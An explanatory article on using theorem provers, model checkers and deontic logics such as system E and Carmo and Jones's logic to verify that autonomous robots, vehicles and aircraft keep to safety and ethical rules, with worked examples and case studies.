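# Automated theorem proving for checking autonomous systems against ethical and safety specifications

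## What does it mean to prove that an autonomous system meets a specification?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find mathematical proofs. It dates from the 1950s. In 1954 Martin Davis programmed a computer to settle statements about the addition of whole numbers, and it proved that the sum of two even numbers is even. Chip makers have since used theorem provers to verify that their processors divide correctly. Researchers now apply theorem provers and related programs to driverless cars, drones, domestic robots and other machines that choose their own actions. They want to establish, before such a machine is put to use, that it will keep to stated rules of safety or ethics, and to do so with more certainty than trials can give. This work is called formal verification.

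*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. Autonomy comes in degrees. For example, a robot may plan its own path to a destination that a remote operator has chosen. Autonomy also varies in scope. A vacuum cleaner that schedules its work around the household handles more functions alone than one that only steers round the furniture. The reasons behind an action can matter as much as the action. A car may break the speed limit because its stored value for the limit is wrong, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, and a regulator may want to treat those cases differently.

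A specification is a statement in formal logic of what the system must or must not do. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, a robot's specification might include the safety property that it never drives into a person and the liveness property that it eventually reaches its charger. Ethical rules often also need operators for obligation and permission.

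The proof applies to a system model, a mathematical description that may be a few formulas, a diagram of states or, in some cases, the program code itself. Most models leave out a great deal. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) compares the skill of choosing the right level of detail to that of designing good tests. The proof also depends on environment assumptions, which are statements about sensors, people or physics that are taken as given. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes this as a fundamental pattern in specifications, in which the system guarantees that certain conditions will hold afterwards if certain others hold beforehand.

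### Deriving and checking

There are two basic ways to pose the problem, which Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, write as two short formulas. Let φ stand for the specification. In deductive verification the engineer writes a logical description of the system, ψ_S, and looks for a proof that the specification follows from it:

⊢ ψ_S ⇒ φ

The symbol ⊢ means "it is provable that". In algorithmic verification the engineer instead builds a model M that defines every possible run of the system, and a program checks that φ is true in all of them:

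M ⊨ φ

For simple enough systems, proving that a specification holds and checking it in every run amount to the same question. Vardi, in *From Löwenheim to PSL and SVA*, illustrates this with an electronic circuit with finitely many states. One can write a single sentence that is true of exactly the sequences of states the circuit can pass through, and the specification holds in every run precisely when that sentence logically implies it. In practice, a proof can cover a system with infinitely many states, such as a vehicle whose position varies continuously. Checking every run works best on a finite model, but it needs far less human ingenuity. Pnueli, in *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, reports a feeling in the field that only a combination of the two methods will cope with really large and complex systems.

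Checking either formula gives a yes-or-no answer. When the model includes chance, such as sensor noise, the task is to compute or bound the probability that the system satisfies the specification, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes.

### Four kinds of tool

An automated theorem prover takes a set of axioms and a conjecture, and searches without human help for a proof that the conjecture follows from the axioms. It returns the proof if it finds one. Otherwise, it may return a countermodel, a situation in which the axioms are true and the conjecture is false, or it may run out of time. These provers work best on statements with many uses of "for every" and "there exists".

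A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any values make a formula true. The formula can mix logic with arithmetic. The solver returns such values, reports that none exist, or stops without an answer. To prove a property, the engineer gives the solver the property's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the property has no counterexample. Many people use SMT solvers indirectly, through other tools. In one project Luckcuck describes, researchers used the program verifier Dafny to model the grasping algorithm of a robotic arm that collects orbital debris. Dafny passed the resulting formulas to the solver Z3, which confirmed three safety properties automatically.

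A model checker explores every possible run of a finite model. It returns either "true" or a counterexample, a run that leads step by step to a violation of the specification. Clarke and colleagues report that some engineers use model checkers only for the counterexamples, because these are so useful in debugging. The main obstacle is state explosion. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten components with ten states each can have ten billion. A checker that stores each state separately can handle about a million. Larger systems need a compact way to represent many states at once, or a simplified model.

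In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, a person or an AI system builds the proof and a small trusted core checks each step. The tool returns a checked proof or points to the step that fails. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) rates theorem proving as much less automatic than model checking and hard to use productively without expertise, but considers its assurance unrivalled because it produces a complete and rigorous proof. In practice, the tools overlap. Isabelle/HOL, for example, can call automated provers to fill in steps.

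Three properties determine how far to trust a tool's answer, or its failure to answer. A tool is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true of the model it was given. It is complete if it can in principle prove every true statement of the kind it handles. A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer, yes or no. Unsoundness is more dangerous than incompleteness because it produces false assurance rather than just missed proofs. A programming error can make a tool unsound even when its underlying method is sound, which is why designers keep the core of a proof assistant small.

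Decidability depends on the logic. First-order logic, which can state facts about all objects or some object, has complete proof methods, so a systematic search with unlimited time will find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the axioms. But Church and Turing showed independently in 1936 that no program can decide every first-order question. If a prover has run all night without a result, an engineer may not know whether the property is false or the proof is long. Some fragments of first-order logic are decidable. Vardi recounts that Löwenheim showed this in 1915 for the fragment in which every predicate describes a single object ("x is mortal") and none relates two ("x is taller than y"). In that fragment, if a countermodel exists, one of limited size exists, and a program can search for it exhaustively.

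### A robot and a person

A small example within Löwenheim's fragment is a robot with one sensor and one rule, in a model whose only objects are moments in time.

- Controller: if the robot goes at time t, its sensor reads clear at t.
- Environment assumption: if a person is near at t, the sensor does not read clear at t.
- Specification: the robot never goes while a person is near.

In symbols, the controller is ∀t (Go(t) → Clear(t)), the assumption is ∀t (Near(t) → ¬Clear(t)), and the specification is ∀t ¬(Go(t) ∧ Near(t)). Many automated provers would prove the specification by refutation, adding its negation to the premises and searching for a contradiction. If the specification is false, then at some moment c the robot goes while a person is near.

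1. If the robot goes at t, the sensor reads clear at t. (Controller)
2. If a person is near at t, the sensor does not read clear at t. (Assumption)
3. The robot goes at c. (Negated specification)
4. A person is near at c. (Negated specification)
5. The sensor reads clear at c. (From 1 and 3)
6. The sensor does not read clear at c. (From 2 and 4)
7. Contradiction. (From 5 and 6)

No such moment c can exist, so the specification holds.

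Without line 2, line 5 still follows, but line 6 does not. The remaining statements are all true together in a world with a single moment, at which the robot goes, the sensor reads clear and a person is near. That world is the countermodel, and it describes a sensor that misses somebody while the controller is unchanged.

A model checker would reach the same result by going through the cases. Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible kinds of moment.

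| Robot goes | Sensor reads clear | Person near | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Assumption |
| Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Controller |
| Yes | No | No | Controller |
| No | Yes | Yes | Assumption |
| No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| No | No | No | Nothing |

Four kinds of moment remain possible, and none of them has the robot going while a person is near. Without the assumption, the first and fifth rows are also possible. The first row is the countermodel, because in it the robot goes while a person is near.

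The table also shows a weakness in the specification. The robot stands still in three of the four surviving rows, and a robot that never moved would pass. Ruling that out requires a liveness property. The model also omits braking distance, so "not going" means stopping instantly. Finally, an engineer has to check that the assumptions are consistent, because any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions. If someone added that the sensor always reads clear and that a person is near at noon, these assumptions together would contradict line 2, and even a sound prover could then prove both the specification and its negation.

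### When an assumption is false

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gave this dependence a general form:

E, S ⊢ R

Here E describes the environment, S describes the behaviour of the machine at its sensors and switches, and R is the result that people want in the world. Jackson uses the word "specification" only for S. In the robot example, S is the controller, E is the assumption and R is the property to prove. Jackson's example is a lift. The sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor switches on will stop the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If wear lets the car coast 10 inches, the same program still satisfies S but stops the car 1.75 inches above the floor.

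Jackson adds that E has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in use, and that human habits are hard to predict. This matters for autonomous vehicles because pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop might well start stepping out in front of them.

Two accidents show the harm a false assumption can do, whether or not a proof relies on it. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a strong tailwind. Its computers released the spoilers and thrust reversers only once the landing gear was compressed on both sides. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left gear 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and those systems began to work only then. For those 9 seconds, the computers' test for "landed" was false although the aircraft was already rolling on one side. The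 aircraft ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment, and two people died. The crew's high approach speed and the water on the runway also contributed.

In the second accident, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and it failed to predict her path because it discarded her tracking history at each change. The design also relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency, and the operator was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash. Even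 a correct proof that the car yields to everyone it classifies as a pedestrian would not have helped her.

Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models and the world, and recommends runtime monitors as one way to bridge it. In one vehicle project that Luckcuck cites, engineers used a model checker to verify that the vehicle always keeps a safe distance from others in the modelled environment. On the road, a monitor compares the surroundings with that model, and if they differ, for example because another car is already too close, the vehicle makes a safe stop. The monitor thus checks an assumption that the verification relied on, though it too depends on sensors.

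### Proof and testing

The usual argument for proof over testing comes from Edsger Dijkstra. His manuscript *EWD268* argues that a program has far too many possible inputs to be proved correct by sampling, so tests can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses a well-known exception. If the set of inputs is finite, testing all of them is a proof. The eight-row table above is such a proof. Model checking extends the idea to models with very many states.

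Testing can use the real machine, an advantage that Dijkstra's argument leaves out. Farrell and colleagues describe further work on grasping orbital debris, where engineers formalised 20 requirements and checked them with static proofs, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical testbed. The experiments revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Simulation is still surprisingly good at finding plain bugs. Luckcuck cites a study of a robot's field trial in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs. *IDDMBSE* (2026), a proposal for engineering autonomous systems, concludes that neither model checking nor testing is enough alone, since model checking needs abstractions that quickly lose fidelity and testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults. It combines both with runtime monitoring. I think that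 is the right division of labour, because proof covers the cases nobody thought to test but rests on assumptions that hardware tests can probe.

### The right specification

Everything so far concerns verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification. Validation establishes that the specification is the right one. In the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, quoted by Luckcuck, verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" A system can fully meet its specification even when the specification is wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot whose control program ranked possible actions by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They used model checking to verify that the program respected the ranking, but they state that this did not validate the ranking against the values of the people concerned.

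Much of the difficulty lies in translating ordinary language into logic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the speeds, road conditions and sensor uncertainty. A formula can be syntactically correct and still misstate the requirement, omit an important exception or introduce an assumption that the physical system does not support. A neural network inside the system typically has no specification to start from, even when the whole system has a formal one.

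One partial remedy is to translate the proved properties back into plain language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests this for robots in dangerous workplaces. Such translation helps most with crude errors. Most readers would probably accept "The robot never goes while a person is near", but a reviewer would still have to think to ask what distance counts as near and whether the robot ever has to move.

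## How are ethical rules written so that a theorem prover can reason with them?

Logicians write ethical rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. First-order logic has no operator for "ought", and reading "ought to" as "does" would lose the difference between a duty and its fulfilment. "The surgeon ought to tell the patient" can be true even when the surgeon keeps silent, while the truth of "the robot never goes while a person is near" depends on what happens in a given run. It is hard to find a deontic logic that stays consistent when somebody breaks a rule, and then to make existing provers work with it.

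### Robots that act only on a proof

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, developed an early proposal in 2005 and 2006. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) suggests that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. The robot should also perform every relevant obligatory action, as far as conflicts between the available actions allow.

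People first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture. Engineers write it as formulas and add general truths (for example, that "later than" is transitive) and facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. A prover then reasons from all of these. If it cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot pauses while human overseers work out the answer with an interactive reasoning tool.

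Bringsjord and colleagues give an example set in an intensive care unit in 2020, then in the future. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a costly drug. R1 could end the life support without authorisation to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither robot does so. The logic, which builds on work by the philosopher John Horty, has one operator for "this agent ought to see to it that" and another for "this agent sees to it that". The researchers assume each of four candidate ethical codes in turn and check whether the best outcome follows.

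| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends the life support | No |
| J* | Everything in J, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
| O* | Everything in O, and R1 does not end the life support | Yes |

Code O fails because it places no duty on R1. A careful reader could see all this without a prover, but the example illustrates a method that a prover could apply to a code with thousands of rules.

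The proof also assumes that the robots fulfil all their obligations of a certain strict kind. The example does not derive this premise from the robots' software, so the result shows only which code leads to the best outcome if the robots obey it. Showing that a particular robot does obey needs a separate proof. The paper also contains a small translation error, where the formula for J* obliges R2 to delay the drug but the English gloss beside it names R1.

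Bringsjord and colleagues admit three difficulties. Reasoning in expressive logics is slow, and the method is useless where nobody can state the governing principles in clear English. It also does not cover what a robot should do after someone has done wrong. The people working with the robots will do wrong even if the robots never do, and standard deontic logic fails in those situations.

### Standard deontic logic

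In standard deontic logic, Op means "it ought to be the case that p". O¬p means that p is prohibited, and ¬O¬p means that p is permitted, because there is no duty to the contrary.

The usual semantics relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. For each world w, the model singles out certain worlds as ideal, meaning that everything that ought to be the case at w is the case in them. Op is true at w if p is true in every one of those ideal worlds. The only other requirement is that each world has at least one ideal world. Two principles follow:

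- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

K holds because, if p is true in every ideal world and q is true wherever p is, then q is true in every ideal world. D, which means that duties never conflict, holds because there is at least one ideal world, and p and ¬p are never both true in the same world.

### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a set of ordinary statements that this logic cannot represent. In Bringsjord and colleagues' version, s stands for "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that the surgery will happen".

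1. Jones ought to perform the surgery. Os
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, Jones tells the patient. O(s → t)
3. If Jones does not perform the surgery, Jones ought not to tell the patient. ¬s → O¬t
4. Jones does not perform the surgery. ¬s

All four could easily be true in a real hospital. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

5. Os → Ot (from 2, by K)
6. Ot (from 1 and 5)
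7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. Contradiction (6 and 7 together violate D)

Because the four statements contradict each other in this logic, a prover can derive from them that any action whatever is obligatory.

Rewriting the formulas does not help much. If line 2 becomes s → Ot, the contradiction disappears, but the new line follows from ¬s, because a conditional with a false first half is true. For the same reason, it would be true that if Jones operates, Jones ought to rob the patient. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from Os, because Jones operates in every ideal world. Either change makes one of the four statements redundant, although in English none of them follows from the others. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives this independence as an example of what a plausible formalisation should preserve.

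Standard deontic logic judges every duty by what happens in ideal worlds, where nobody has broken a duty, so a rule about what to do after a violation never applies in those worlds. Logicians call such rules contrary-to-duty obligations. They are common in practice. For example, someone who is late should apologise, and a driver who has hit something should pull over.

### Obligations that depend on circumstances

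Dyadic deontic logic replaces Op with a two-place operator, O(p/q), which means "it ought to be the case that p, given q". Lennart Åqvist's system E interprets this operator by ranking worlds from better to worse. O(p/q) is true if p holds in all the best of the worlds where q holds. An unconditional duty is one whose condition is trivially true.

Jones's duties become O(s), O(t/s) and O(¬t/¬s). The following ranking satisfies all three.

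| Rank | Jones operates | Jones tells the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | No |
| Third | Yes | No |
| Worst | No | Yes |

In the best world overall, Jones operates. In the best world where Jones operates, Jones tells the patient. In the best world where Jones does not operate, Jones does not tell the patient. If this last world is the actual one, ¬s (Jones does not operate) is also true, so Chisholm's four statements are consistent.

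System E achieves this by blocking the inference from O(¬t/¬s) and the fact ¬s to an unconditional duty not to tell the patient. The unconditional duty to tell still holds in this ranking, because Jones tells in the best world overall. Anyone who wants practical advice from system E has to include the known facts in the condition.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a dyadic logic in which obligations can depend on what is still possible. Their models give each world w a set av(w) of actual alternatives and a larger set pv(w) of potential ones. A function ob gives the propositions that are obligatory in any context, where a context is a set of worlds. An actual obligation holds in the context av(w) and can still be broken there. A primary obligation, which some papers call ideal, is defined in the same way with pv(w).

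Suppose it is now settled that Jones will not operate, but Jones could still either tell the patient or not. Then no world in av(w) includes surgery. Carmo and Jones require an obligation in one context to carry over to any narrower context in which it can still be met. The duty not to tell the patient if there is no surgery therefore becomes an actual obligation. If pv(w) still includes worlds in which Jones operates, the duty to operate remains as a primary obligation. The logic can express both what Jones should have done and what Jones should do now.

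This logic has also needed repair. Benzmüller and colleagues note that Kjos-Hanssen found a limitation in it, and *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), a study of EU legislation, cites a revised version that Carmo and Jones published in 2022. Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to remain open for quite some time, which is a reason not to build a prover around any single logic.

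### Translating deontic logic into higher-order logic

Writing a good prover for a new logic takes years of expert work. Benzmüller's alternative, shallow semantical embedding, translates the logic into higher-order logic (HOL), which already has good provers. A deontic formula is true at some worlds and false at others, so HOL can represent it as a predicate, a function that takes a world and returns true or false. HOL can also define functions that take other functions as inputs, so each deontic operator becomes a function from predicates to predicates.

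The definition of conditional obligation in system E is:

O(ψ/φ) = λx. ∀w ((φ w ∧ ∀y (φ y → R w y)) → ψ w)

Here "λx" marks a function whose input is the world x, and R w y means that w is at least as good as y. The part before the last arrow picks out the best φ-worlds, which are the worlds where φ is true that are at least as good as every other world where φ is true. The whole formula requires ψ to be true in all of them. The input x does not appear on the right, because in system E the same conditional obligations hold at every world.

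Jones's duty not to tell the patient, given no surgery, translates into:

∀w ((¬s(w) ∧ ∀y (¬s(y) → R w y)) → ¬t(w))

The expanded formula contains only ordinary logic and a relation R, with no deontic operators, so any prover for higher-order logic (HOL) can work on it. The full embedding of system E takes about 30 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Users still type deontic formulas, and Isabelle/HOL expands the definitions in the background. They can also use HOL's quantifiers to write rules about all patients or all properties.

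A translation is useful only if it preserves the original logic. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, proved this for the logic of Carmo and Jones. Their faithfulness theorem is:

⊨_DDL φ if and only if {AV, PV1, PV2, OB1, …, OB5} ⊨_HOL vld⌊φ⌋

The left side means that φ is valid in Carmo and Jones's logic, or true at every world of every model. On the right, ⌊φ⌋ is the translation of φ, vld means "true at every world", and the eight names in brackets are HOL axioms that state the conditions on av, pv and ob. If a sound HOL prover derives the translation from the axioms, the original formula is valid. Conversely, if the original formula is valid, its translation follows from the axioms. The proof shows how to turn any model of Carmo and Jones's logic into a HOL model in which each formula is true at the same worlds, and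 how to go back.

The theorem does not guarantee that the computer code matches the definitions on paper, so Benzmüller and colleagues recommend benchmark tests. It also does not guarantee that every proof passes Isabelle's trusted core. For a few lemmas about the logic, external provers found proofs that Isabelle could not reconstruct, and Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent left those lemmas marked as unproved in the file. The theorem covers the logic as it stood in 2018, before the revision.

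### LogiKEy and a data-protection rule

Benzmüller and colleagues built LogiKEy, a framework and library of embeddings of logics for designing ethical and legal reasoners. Its bottom layer holds the logics, its middle layer holds theories written in them, such as a data-protection law or a moral philosophy, and its top layer holds applications. In the intended application, an AI planner proposes an action and a separate ethical reasoner assesses it before the machine carries it out. If a theory produces unwanted results in one logic, the designer can switch to another without building a new prover.

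The first case study comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The example combines three duties with one fact:

- Personal data must be processed lawfully.
- If data has been processed unlawfully, it must be erased.
- If data is processed lawfully, it must be kept, for example because of a contract with the customer.
- Some of a customer's data has been processed unlawfully.

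The duty to keep data comes from outside the GDPR, but a company could easily be subject to both that duty and the GDPR. The four statements have the same structure as Chisholm's paradox. When Benzmüller and colleagues encoded them in standard deontic logic, an automated prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The provers also derived a duty to erase the data, a duty not to erase it, and a duty to kill Mary, a person who does not appear in the rules.

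The same rules were consistent in system E. Nitpick, a model finder that comes with Isabelle, found a model of them and a countermodel showing that the duty to kill Mary does not follow from them.

A model finder tests a set of rules for consistency by trying to build a small model, which is a situation in which all the rules are true. It fixes a size, for example two possible worlds and one person, and then searches the possible combinations of who does what, which worlds are better, and which duties hold. If it finds a model, the rules cannot contradict each other. If it finds none, the rules may still be consistent, because their only models may be larger or infinite. Designers therefore also use a prover to try to derive a contradiction. In the standard-logic version of the GDPR example, Nitpick found no model, which was only a warning, but the prover derived a contradiction, which showed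 that the rules were inconsistent. In the system E version, the provers ran out of time without finding a contradiction, which proves nothing, but a model showed that the rules were consistent.

Even with consistent rules, a machine can get the wrong advice if its query omits a relevant fact. By the definition of system E, the GDPR rules still imply that data must be kept if the query states only that the data is protected, because the processing was lawful in the best worlds where this holds. The duty to erase the data follows only if the query also states that the processing was unlawful. A smart home that omitted this fact would get a correct proof that it must keep data it should erase.

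### Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency

The second case study is a whole moral theory. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose is rationally committed to a principle of universal rights, which he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
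3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. The same holds for every agent, so every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. András Kornai has proposed the principle as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence, arguing that a machine which recognised humans as agents would have to respect their rights or contradict itself.

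Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL. They extended Carmo and Jones's logic with quantifiers and with the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. They defined a right in terms of duties: a person has a right to something if it is obligatory that nobody interferes with it. They then tried to prove each step, and found that the argument needed premises that Gewirth had not stated:

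- **Goodness.** If an agent regards something as necessarily good, and it is possible, then it ought to be brought about.
- **Interference.** Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is no longer actually possible.
- **Ability.** If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This replaces the usual principle that "ought" implies "can", and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller consider it closer to Gewirth's own text.

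With these additions, Isabelle can check the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. Nitpick found a model of the axioms with two worlds and one individual, which confirms that they are consistent.

The premises remain open to dispute. The goodness premise moves from "I value this" to "this ought to happen", and a sceptic about Gewirth's argument would probably object to that step. The interference premise is stronger than it looks because it works in both directions, which implies that if illness makes a person's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. The consistency test provides only limited reassurance because it uses a world with one inhabitant, while the theory concerns what people owe each other. Still, critics can now examine an exact list of axioms and immediately see which steps of the proof fail without them.

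Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used Nitpick to check whether their logic makes everything that is true obligatory. Some logics have this fault, which would make moral criticism impossible even though no contradiction appears. Nitpick found a countermodel, so their logic does not have it.

### The objection that HOL is undecidable

Like first-order logic, higher-order logic (HOL) is undecidable. Researchers in knowledge representation often object that this makes it impractical, and many prefer restricted logics with fast, guaranteed answers.

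Benzmüller and colleagues reply that what matters is the problem a user actually poses. HOL, like first-order logic, has decidable fragments. System E is decidable, and a shallow embedding can translate decidable problems, such as those in propositional modal logic, into such fragments. Isabelle/HOL and the automated prover Leo-III then pass these problems to SMT solvers and other specialised tools. In the case studies, the provers answered the relevant questions in a reasonable time.

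The reply works well for design, where an engineer can wait, simplify a rule or choose another logic. But the tools have failed even in design. When a student, Paul Meder, embedded a logic that combines time with agents' choices in Isabelle, the model finders gave no useful response because the logic has only infinite models and they search only for finite ones.

The reply is less convincing for a machine that must answer while operating. Benzmüller and colleagues say that their GDPR experiment demonstrates reasoning about violations at run time, but it involved only two people and two pieces of data, and they describe it as a first step. A robot also needs a policy for when the prover runs out of time. Bringsjord and colleagues propose that it suspend its behaviour and ask a human. That is sensible when the robot is about to end someone's life support, but less so when suspending would delay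 a dose of pain relief.

### Other encodings, and rules about time

Bringsjord's group instead developed its own logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which combines obligation with quantifiers and distinguishes types of object. The group has used versions of it to model false beliefs and weakness of will. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) applies it to a traditional principle about harmful side effects. Even with consistent rules, an agent may have to make an ethical decision based on conflicting reports from other agents, a problem that *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) addresses.

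Many duties also concern time. A lender may have to treat applicants equally at every stage, or explain a refusal within a month. Priya and Rao designed a deontic temporal logic for such requirements. It combines obligation, permission and prohibition with operators such as "always". Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, report that Priya and Rao used it to specify properties such as fairness and explainability, then used automated theorem proving to evaluate the approach on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a program that some US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

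A rule in this style, with G for "always", might be:

G ∀x ∀y (SameExceptRace(x, y) → O(SameScore(x, y)))

A fairness rule might require that two defendants who differ only in race always receive the same score. A prover can work out what follows from this rule and a list of facts about defendants. Someone still has to decide, from the data, which defendants count as the same except for race. Much of the dispute about fairness is about that decision, because a postcode or an arrest record can be closely linked to race.

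*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses a similar logic for research that looks for signs of mental illness in people's financial data. The rules come from an institutional ethics review, a data-protection assessment, the research literature and the EU's AI Act, and the framework compiles them into logical constraints for verification. It covers data collection and modelling, the main stages of current research in the field, but not deployment or monitoring.

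Drechsler and Plump give each ethical property a priority instead of using deontic operators. For example, protecting life has priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. They can also mark a property, such as non-discrimination, as a strict rule. A short C program compares possible actions from the highest priority down and ranks higher the one with fewer violations at the first level where they differ. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, the program ranks a lie above a truthful answer that endangers the person's life. The rule against lying needs no written exception, and the program still records the lie as a violation. If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that the ethical model cannot decide between them.

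This method handles violations without Chisholm's paradox because it ranks the available actions by how bad they are, much as system E ranks worlds. Its weakness is that it records only whether an action violates a property. An action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a thousand both count as one violation of the duty to protect life. If the action that endangers one person also required a lie, and the two actions were otherwise equal, the program would tell the truth and endanger the thousand.

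## How is an agent's decision-making checked against an ethical policy?

After choosing an ethical policy, people still have to show that the machine's program follows it. They can rarely prove this for a whole aircraft or robot, because the proof would have to cover its motion, its sensors and everyone it might meet. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues, originally at the University of Liverpool, check only the part of the program that makes the high-level decisions. That part is often small enough for a model checker to cover completely.

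### Separating decisions from control

In one architecture, high-level decisions are made by a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions based on explicitly stored beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. A belief is a statement such as "the brakes have failed", which may be false. An intention is a goal that the agent is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. An aircraft might have the plan "when the goal is to take off, if all is well and there is a route, follow the route". Separate control software turns "follow the route" into commands to the engine and steering, and sensor readings reach the agent as beliefs. Certification authorities are familiar with this kind of control software because ordinary aircraft use it. Proofs about the vehicle's motion need other methods.

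The agent represents the world as a short list of beliefs. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis gives the example of an agent with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. The agent can hold both beliefs, either one, or neither. A model checker runs the agent in all four cases and confirms that whenever it believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop.

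The engineer does not have to say how likely each combination is or model the road. But as Fisher puts it, verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does. For example, if the camera misses an obstacle, the robot can hit it without violating the property.

An early application concerned law rather than ethics. In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues programmed an agent to control an uncrewed aircraft and used a model checker to verify it against a small subset of the UK's Rules of the Air.

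### What the AJPF model checker explores

Most of this work uses the model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It belongs to MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages), a set of tools that also includes interpreters for several BDI languages. AJPF runs the agent's program on a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point in a run and continue differently.

The agent runs until it looks for new information. Code called the verification environment then supplies a selection of beliefs, and the agent continues. When the run ends or reaches a state that the model checker AJPF has already examined, AJPF returns to the last point where it can supply a different selection and tries that one, until none are left. Throughout this search, AJPF checks the agent against the specification, which engineers write in temporal logic with an extra operator, B, for "the agent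 believes".

Many model checkers work on a simplified description of a program, which may not match the program itself. AJPF can avoid this problem by executing the agent's actual program, but this takes more computing resources, and AJPF cannot handle very large searches.

### A ranked policy for an uncrewed aircraft

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified that an agent executes the plan it believes is the most ethical available. They had already worked out the method for an uncrewed aircraft in a 2013 conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

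The policy ranks ethical concerns by how bad it is to violate them. In general, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging other property. What counts as harm depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. The designers therefore write a specific list for each phase of flight and give each concern a number, with higher numbers for more serious concerns.

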